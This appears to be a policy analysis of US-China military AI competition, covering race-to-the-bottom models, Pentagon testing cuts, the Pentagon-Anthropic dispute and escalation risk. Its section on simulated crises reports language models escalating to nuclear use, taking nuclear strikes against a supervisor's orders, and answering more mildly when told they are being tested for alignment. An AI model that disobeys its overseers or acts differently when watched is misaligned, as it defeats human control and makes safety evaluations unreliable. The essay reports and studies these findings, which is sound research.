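Wallace's test suits expensive weapons such as battleships and missiles, because a state that builds many of them has to spend much more. Small drones are cheap enough that a state can buy many without a large rise in spending. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a programme to buy about 340,000 of them over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. That is a very large increase in weapons for less than 0.1 per cent of the 2027 request. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and, in Scharre's words, "basically neutralised" Russia's Black Sea fleet, whose warships cost hundreds of millions.

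Software shows up even less in a budget, because copying a better targeting program to every drone costs almost nothing. A military that adopts a commercial model also benefits from private spending that never appears in its accounts.

A military can also pay for AI by buying less of something else. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect the money for cheap autonomous ones if Congress rejected the reconciliation bill. If the United States and China both did this, they could automate their forces rapidly without unusual growth in spending. This would not count as an arms race under Wallace's test, but each side would still have good reason to worry about the other.

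A budget can show whether military AI competition is consuming a growing share of the two countries' wealth, but it can't show that the competition is mild. Rising spending of that kind is one of the harms of an arms race, but probably not the main one people fear from AI.

Scharre suggests that a looser sense of the term, from biology, fits better. Biologists speak of an arms race when predators and prey keep adapting to each other, for example when both evolve to run faster and neither gains on the other. Two militaries might likewise automate more and more of their decisions to keep up with each other's speed. Establishing whether this is happening would require knowing which decisions each military has automated and whether it did so in response to the other. Both are much harder to discover than the size of a budget, so observers who call the competition an arms race in this sense should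 be less certain.

### What race language does

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. It can create fear, make cooperation between countries harder and discourage public debate about how to use the technology. It may also be self-fulfilling, because when officials in one country announce that they are in a race, officials in the other may speed up, which makes the announcement look correct.

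Officials who talk this way may be thinking only of their audience at home. Scharre notes that American policymakers have emphasised speed to get a slow bureaucracy moving. In a 2020 article in *Wired*, Will Roper, then in charge of buying equipment for the US Air Force, warned about a "digital arms race with China" and wrote that the country "must wake up fast". He was addressing Americans, but Chinese officers can read the article too, as they can Hegseth's memorandum.

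It is harder to show that talk of an arms race has changed what anyone did. The Pentagon sped up its drone programme after officials saw Chinese drones at a parade, and they would presumably have worried about those drones even if nobody had called the competition a race. China also has reasons to automate its forces that are unrelated to American speeches. Race talk probably makes such reactions stronger, but nobody has measured by how much.

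Khlaaf and Myers West are more concerned about who benefits. Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the earliest formal methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought experts should estimate the risks, but that in a democracy other people should decide how much risk is acceptable.

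No such limits exist for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety" have filled the gap, which leaves the companies to set the limits on the risks of their own products. They argue that these groups have used the supposed race with China to justify looser standards. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which the United States lowers its standards for fear of losing to China, fields unreliable systems, and is weaker as a result. This prophecy depends on whether racing lowers safety, which is a separate question.

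The historical comparison is the best part of their argument. The United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union and still developed strict ways of deciding how much nuclear risk to accept, so an arms race is not a sufficient reason to abandon such limits. But Starr developed his methods for power stations, which would not have helped the United States win a war. A general might reply that a weapon is different because delaying one also puts a country at a military disadvantage. As with Luckey and Sankar, the companies' self-interest doesn't make them wrong about China.

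Rejecting the term can also mislead the public. Scharre's 2021 article begins by saying there is no AI arms race, and a reader who stopped there could easily conclude that there was little to worry about, though Scharre thinks the opposite. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) holds that "arms race dynamics are already observable". It uses the term more loosely than Wallace did, to mean that countries test AI in smaller wars and that the results spread, including among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If this is right, the competition is real even though it fails the spending test. A government that denied the competition would have trouble explaining why it needed agreements with its rivals, since there would be nothing to restrain.

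Changing the term might not change much. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". He was calling for more investment, so denying that the United States was racing helped his case. "Adoption competition" is more accurate, but it could also be used to argue for speed, because Hegseth already measures success by how quickly the military adopts AI. Officials would do less harm by saying specifically what a rival has built and how they know. Other people can check a claim that China has shown an autonomous drone at a parade, and that claim leaves open whether the best response is to build more drones, test the existing ones or negotiate.

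## Does competition lead militaries to field unsafe AI?

Competition over AI could cause a race to the bottom on safety even if it isn't an arms race. The claim is that a military tests less than it would without a rival. This is much harder to prove than poor testing alone, because budgets, politics and carelessness also produce unreliable equipment.

### A model of the race to the bottom

The best-known theoretical argument comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Their model has several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, though they think it also fits other races where the winner gains a great deal.

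Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner avoids a disaster with probability *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the other team. At *e* = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at *e* = 1, it considers that win as bad as a disaster.

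Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to *μ*. A small *μ* means that skill makes little difference compared with skimping on precautions. If both teams have chosen the same *s*, one of them might consider cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
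- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster. This costs it *ε*/2.

Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), capped at 1. With *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.25, and the risk of disaster is 75 per cent. If *e* falls to 0.5, they choose 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. At *e* = 0.25, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. Adding competitors increases the risk. With *e* = 1, five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.1.

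At *e* = 1, both teams would do better if both took full precautions. Each would have an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.125. But each could then gain by cutting its own safety slightly, as in Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 0.5:

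| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 75% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 83% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 83% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and when both teams' capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. This is a problem for proposals to let rivals see into each other's AI projects, such as the one Hendrycks and colleagues make for data centres. But the model covers only information about how capable a rival is, and an inspector could instead confirm that a rival was testing its systems properly. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other.

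Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for a real contest, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing what would make a race worse, such as greater hostility or a technology for which winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

### When the state that is behind takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a contest between states more closely. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands well. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that masters the technology completely can deploy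 it without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

In this model, how much risk a state takes depends partly on its position. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck can hope to win fairly, and those far behind give up. A runner who is behind, but close enough to win by cutting a corner, has the most reason to cheat. So if the two states are very hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, the risk of disaster falls when it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, the one behind prefers to wait, and the risk rises when it catches up.

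Pentagon officials believed in 2025 that the United States was behind China in uncrewed combat aircraft. This model predicts the most corner-cutting when a rich country thinks it is slightly behind a hostile rival. The model assumes that both states know exactly who is ahead and by how much. The United States and China don't know this, so an American official who exaggerates China's lead could create some of the same pressure.

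Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states avoid the most powerful version when each use carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, they deploy it at every stage. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using the technology. Further improvements would then reduce the danger again. The Pentagon has counted on a similar effect in promoting "Responsible AI" as a way to speed adoption, but it sees the extra use as a benefit.

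A later model, in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), suggests that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If so, the pressure to neglect safety should be weaker for targeting software, where a lead of a few months probably decides very little, than for superintelligence.

### What the models leave out

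Both models assume that a less cautious competitor is more likely to win, which is often false for weapons. A drone that attacks its own side's vehicles is ineffective as well as unsafe, and an army that rushes it into service is worse off than if it had waited. Stafford and colleagues allow for a technology that fails, but in their model the more powerful version always has a better chance of success.

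The models also assume that the race ends. Militaries field a system, watch it fail, repair it and field it again, sometimes for decades. Unlike a team in Armstrong's model, they therefore have chances to correct a mistake. But they are also always under pressure to hurry, because there is always another version to field.

Perhaps the models' largest omission is the division of responsibility within the state. In the models, a single decision-maker picks the level of safety and suffers the consequences. In a real weapons programme, one office sets the deadline, another runs the tests, a contractor wants to be paid, and pilots fly the aircraft. The people who choose how much testing to do may lose more from missing a deadline than from an accident.

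### What happened with the V-22

In April 2000, a V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed and killed 19 American service members. The cause was a vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends too quickly into its own disturbed air and loses lift. The programme had planned 103 tests of this hazard but carried out only 33, and GAO attributed the shortfall to "schedule pressures", according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing possible.

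The schedule and funding were American, and no rival was about to field such an aircraft first. An ordinary budget deadline can also rush a programme, so a rushed AI programme is not good evidence of a race. But the case also makes the theory more plausible, because a rival is a good reason to set a deadline. Hegseth, for example, cites the race to justify the six-month deadlines in his January 2026 strategy.

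Militaries also tolerate accidents that would end most civilian projects. Four V-22s crashed during development, killing 30 people, and the Pentagon continued with the aircraft. From 2006 to 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the armed forces. Commanders regard some accidents as an unavoidable part of preparing to fight.

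War seems to raise that tolerance. Stafford and colleagues point out that over 15,000 people died in aviation accidents in the United States during the Second World War, as the US military moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. This is better evidence than the V-22 that an enemy makes a military accept more danger. But it isn't clear how many of the deaths resulted from inadequately tested aircraft, because the military was also training enormous numbers of new pilots.

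Their other wartime example is the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained when the first test went ahead in July 1945. The United States had begun the project partly because it feared a German bomb, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so that fear can't explain why the test took place. Rivalry may start a dangerous programme that then continues for other reasons.

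### Changes to American testing since 2025

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation so that somebody independent of the service buying a weapon would judge whether it works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He said that a review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

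His January 2026 strategy went further by creating the board that can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules. The board can't waive a law that forbids full production of a major weapon until the testing director has reported on it. But a commercial AI model that the Pentagon installs within 30 days of its release is not usually a major weapons programme, so much of its testing depends on rules that the board can waive.

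These changes make it more likely that a faulty system will reach soldiers, but they aren't evidence that one has. Nobody has publicly traced an AI failure to a waived test or to the cuts to the office. Those cuts also make such a failure harder to trace, because the office's reports were one of the main ways Congress and the public learned that a weapon didn't work.

Competition explains the January strategy better than the staff cuts. Hegseth justified the strategy by citing a race. He ordered the staff cuts while the administration was cutting jobs across the federal government, including at many agencies that have nothing to do with China. He might well have cut the testing office even without a rival, although faster delivery was one of his reasons.

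There is little comparable evidence about China and Russia, since neither publishes audits like the one on the V-22. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports that Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher accident rate than American ones. This suggests that Moscow accepts more risk, but the comparison doesn't cover AI. Russia's uncrewed armoured vehicle performed badly in Syria, but using a prototype in a war is also a way to test it. The Chinese procurement records show what the PLA wants to buy, but not how it checks what it gets. Its researchers complain about a shortage of realistic data, which implies that thorough testing would be difficult for them.

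American shortcuts are therefore easier to document than Chinese or Russian ones, but that doesn't mean the United States is the most reckless of the three. The difference also lets American officials assume, without much evidence, that their rivals skip tests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A military can also remove safeguards that its suppliers want to keep. The Pentagon tried to do this with Claude, an Anthropic model that American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Much of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's account of the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

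Anthropic and the Pentagon started on good terms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It had already relaxed its usage policy to let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But the policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

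In the autumn of 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences a mistake might have. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon could have tested the claim about weapons, which is technical, but the argument about surveillance is mostly political. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

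Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but demanded that the company accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

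The Pentagon made the label formal on 3 March. Three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The government normally reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

Hegseth had told Anthropic that none of his many other suppliers had raised such concerns, and the Pentagon turned to some of them. Under his "any lawful use" rule, a replacement would have to accept what Anthropic had refused unless officials made an exception. The military still used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

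### The court rulings

The Pentagon had used two different laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the company had to sue in two courts. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the label while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in California, holding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, denied it a fair process and broken the law on supply-chain risks. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, but argued that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic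 because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that officials had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks they considered authorised. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned what the company did, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

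The rulings are compatible because they concern different laws, and the majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with the decision in California. In practice, Anthropic still lost. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, although the ruling doesn't bar the company from the rest of the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

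### Rivalry or domestic politics

The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army that plans around a model must be able to rely on it to do what officers ask in a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) complains of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael made a similar point on CNBC in November, saying that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, which is the work military suppliers do.

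Michael's description doesn't match the record in California, where the only restrictions left in dispute were those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The government also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could change it through updates. The worry about updates is reasonable, but it applies to every company that sells the Pentagon a model and later updates it.

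Rivalry helps explain why the Pentagon wanted a contract without limits. Hegseth put the "any lawful use" requirement in a document about winning a race, and he said he wouldn't use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Officials who expect to fight China may want to allow every use, including ones today's models aren't ready for.

Competition does much less to explain why the Pentagon punished Anthropic. If the Pentagon only wanted a supplier with fewer conditions, it could have ended the agreement and bought from someone else. Judge Lin said it was free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. Banning contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence, gave the military no extra capability. Hegseth also threatened to declare the company essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. After the ban, his department kept negotiating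 and told Anthropic that "we are very close here".

Competition probably explains the government's demand, but domestic politics explains most of the retaliation against Anthropic. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in his announcement, and Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of it. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials argued in court that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). People equally concerned about China could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the dispute.

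The dispute does not prove that the Pentagon fields unsafe AI. Nothing in the court record shows that it used Claude, or planned to use it, to choose and attack targets without human involvement. Officials wanted to decide for themselves whether to use it this way, and a military can reject a supplier's limits while keeping strict limits of its own. But the Pentagon removed this outside check while it was also weakening its own testing rules.

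The dispute does resemble Armstrong's model in one respect, if the competitors are companies instead of states. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's concerns because other suppliers had not raised them. A company that insists on a safeguard can lose the work to one that doesn't, and the Pentagon needs only one willing company to get its terms. Anthropic was able to resist this pressure, keeping its limits and still going public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would find it much harder to refuse.

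### Commanders want weapons that work

The main reason to doubt the race to the bottom is that soldiers suffer when their weapons fail, so commanders want equipment they can trust. As Scharre points out, militaries often make equipment tougher than the commercial version, even if it becomes heavier or harder to use.

That incentive works well when failures are frequent, obvious and harmful to the people using the weapon. A crew whose drone keeps missing will soon complain or stop using it. The incentive works badly for rare failures. A V-22 could fly many times without entering a vortex ring state, so a programme could skip most of the tests for that hazard and still have an aircraft that seemed to work. Machine learning systems may have many such hazards, and commanders who want dependable systems may have no good way to tell whether they have them. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who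 advise the Pentagon, warned that the reliability of deep neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, was immature and that it was unclear whether engineers could verify these networks in the usual ways.

The incentive is also weak when other people suffer the harm. The strike on the school in Minab didn't make the United States lose a battle. A military that judges its software by how quickly it produces targets may consider it a success even if some of the targets are wrong. It may also consider a system a success even if the system slightly raises the chance of an unwanted war, because no exercise or ordinary operation would reveal the problem.

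Competition may lead militaries to skip tests for rare failures and for harm to outsiders, because those tests take time and their benefits are hard to see. It is unlikely to make them knowingly field weapons that fail in everyday use. The evidence that competition leads militaries to skip tests is incomplete. American officials have cited a race when setting deadlines and loosening testing rules, but no public case shows an AI weapon failing because its makers were hurrying to beat a rival. The most direct evidence would be a record of which tests Hegseth's board has waived, why it waived them, and how each system later performed.

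## Could faster, more automated forces make wars harder to control?

A weapon can pass every test its owner sets and still help to start or widen a war if the enemy's weapons react to it in a way nobody expected. Competition over speed makes this more likely, because the easiest way to react sooner is often to let weapons act without waiting for a person to decide.

### How speed could push people out of decisions

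Suppose two navies patrol the same strait, and each needs two minutes to respond to a threat. Sensors and computers take 30 seconds, and officers spend the other 90 deciding whether to fire. One navy then automates the decision and can respond in 30 seconds. Doubling the speed of its sensors and computers would save the other navy only 15 seconds, while removing the officers' review would save 90. To that navy, the review now looks like the most likely reason it would lose a ship, though it seemed prudent when both sides had it.

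When two opposing navies have both automated, their systems react to each other. One ship's software might classify the other's radar beam as the start of an attack and jam it. The other ship's software might classify the jamming the same way and open fire. Both systems would be following their rules. Each navy might have tested its own system thoroughly, but neither could have tested the two together, because neither has the other's software.

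Robert Work's 2016 question about rivals who "go to Terminators", which Scharre quotes in his lecture slides, is about the choice the second navy faces. Work didn't want the United States to go first. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said that year, according to the Daily Herald. But he made an exception for things that happen too fast for people to react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. The exception is reasonable for any one system, since a person would be too late to help. But it also covers the kinds of fighting in which two automated systems could most easily act before the people in charge of them can respond.

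Some Chinese military writers expect the competition to end in a battlefield "singularity", an idea Scharre also discusses in his 2021 article. At that point, combat would move too fast for people to follow, and commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. This is a prediction, not Chinese policy, but it gives American planners who read it another reason to automate.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the slower side must match the faster one. Work asked about machines that decide faster "even if they're bad", but an enemy that makes bad decisions quickly may lose. Speed is decisive when the first shot determines who wins, as it can between two ships or between a missile and the system meant to stop it. It matters much less in planning an offensive or deciding whether to start a war, where a day's delay may do no harm. The pressure to remove people from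 decisions should therefore be strong in a few kinds of combat and fairly weak elsewhere.

Work didn't see speed as a threat to peace. In Eliason's *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (2017), he said that the American effort was meant to restore deterrence and make a major war less likely. But Breaking Defense (2017) reported that he also admitted nobody knew how large numbers of narrow AI systems would behave together, because no military had yet put enough of them on one network to find out. He proposed operational testing, but the Pentagon has since halved the staff of the office that oversees such tests, and even a much larger office could only guess at how Chinese systems would respond.

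### The flash crash and the five-second pause

The best-known case of automated systems going wrong together comes from finance. On 6 May 2010, an American investment firm set out to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

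The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's algorithm sold faster, even though there were no more real buyers than before. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

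At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The pause gave other traders a moment to notice that prices were low and to start buying. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover, even though the firm's algorithm, which had started the trouble, kept selling until 2:51.

Regulators soon added longer halts. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. A committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

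The crash shows that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, even when each follows its owner's instructions. A similar episode in a war could be harder to stop, because war has no equivalent of the exchange that stopped every E-Mini trade at once, and a commander who pauses alone may give the other side a chance to attack. A missile strike also can't be undone the way the exchanges cancelled many of the trades made at absurd prices that afternoon.

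The comparison with the flash crash also exaggerates the danger because a trade takes milliseconds, while a drone has to fly to its target and an army eventually runs out of missiles. People would usually have some time to intervene between exchanges of fire. They would have the least time in cyber and electronic warfare, where almost nothing has to travel or be reloaded. The flash crash is therefore a better argument that a small clash could begin by accident than that machines could escalate it into a major war.

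### What language models do in simulated crises

Language models used in a military headquarters might recommend escalation to people who have little time to question the advice. Researchers have studied this risk by asking models to play national leaders.

Much of this work began with a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, which tested five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, one model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). It chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for moves such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no predictable pattern. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

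Elbaum and Panter reran part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They reduced its average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before it acted reduced the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict these models are premature, but they tested only one model in one starting scenario. And if under 50 words of instruction can make a model escalate much less, a careless or aggressive officer can presumably make it escalate more just as easily.

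Newer models still raise this concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them. The study found catastrophic actions that nobody had asked for, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

The most alarming results come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at a military target in the fighting. Each model made 14 appearances,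 counting its game against itself twice:

| Model | Used a tactical nuclear weapon | Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear action, from a warning to a strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

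GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won 75 per cent of its games when there was one. In his main text, Payne attributes both of the model's all-out wars to a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's nuclear action with a more extreme one. But in some footnotes he says that the model chose all-out war, so the cause is uncertain.

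The rules explain some of this behaviour. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further. A threat to destroy cities counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models didn't see the numerical scores, but they saw how the territory changed. The instructions also discouraged restraint. In one scenario, the models read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that backing down would drive allies to the rival. A model that refuses to make concessions under such instructions may only be responding to them.

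Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which used single questions with no territory to win. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

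Both studies included GPT-5.2, so the choice of models can't explain all of the difference. Some of it arises because the risk accumulates over repeated turns. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would have about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the pressure of the game probably explains much of the rest.

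Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent, which is more worrying for a headquarters. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and the study can't show which answers were right.

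A model may also behave better when it is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence saying that he was testing their alignment with human values. The models may just have followed a hint about what mattered, so the result doesn't prove that they were being deceptive. Even so, a military that tells a model it is being tested for safety could end up buying a more aggressive adviser than the test results suggested.

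*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that war was 16.3 percentage points more likely with several powers than with two, and also more likely when the game had a known end point. The second result fits Payne's finding about deadlines. Both sides struck first less often when the models could communicate, which is some support for keeping lines of communication open in a crisis.

None of these games had human leaders who feared for their families or had to answer to voters. Payne and Jensen had no human players to compare with the models, so their figures don't show that people would have been more restrained. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a model's advice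 depends heavily on how someone asks for it, but they give little indication of how often AI would cause a war.

### Advice, defence, attack and nuclear command

The danger depends on what a military automates. A decision-support system leaves the decision to a person, so it can't start a flash war by itself. Its main risk is automation bias, which the military can largely control by giving commanders more time whenever the situation allows.

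Speed is most necessary in automated defence, because people often can't react to an incoming missile in time. A defensive system that makes a mistake may shoot down an airliner, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did after trusting a label that misidentified it. But a weapon that fires only at things approaching it is less likely to set off a chain of attacks than one that searches for targets.

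Among military uses of AI, autonomous attack carries the greatest risk of unintended escalation. If a software fault causes a drone to strike a radar station across a border, the victim can't tell from the attack that it was unintended. Under Payne's accident rule, which imitates this situation, only the player whose action had gone too far knew that it was an accident. Even if the attacker's government apologises at once, the victim has to decide whether to believe it while more drones may be on their way.

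A mistake in nuclear command would be by far the worst, but countries should have the least reason to compete on speed there. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can retaliate hours or days later, so it gains little from automating a response within seconds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will control any decision to use these weapons, but AI could still affect what those people believe. Fujimoto and Benz report that the Pentagon's plan to link all its forces in one network and use AI to analyse the incoming data includes nuclear command and control. A president could make the final decision personally but base it on an automated assessment that nobody had time to check.

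### Tempo and escalation in recent wars

No publicly known war has started or spread because two automated systems reacted to each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but militaries have only recently begun to field these systems in large numbers, and they would probably keep such an incident secret.

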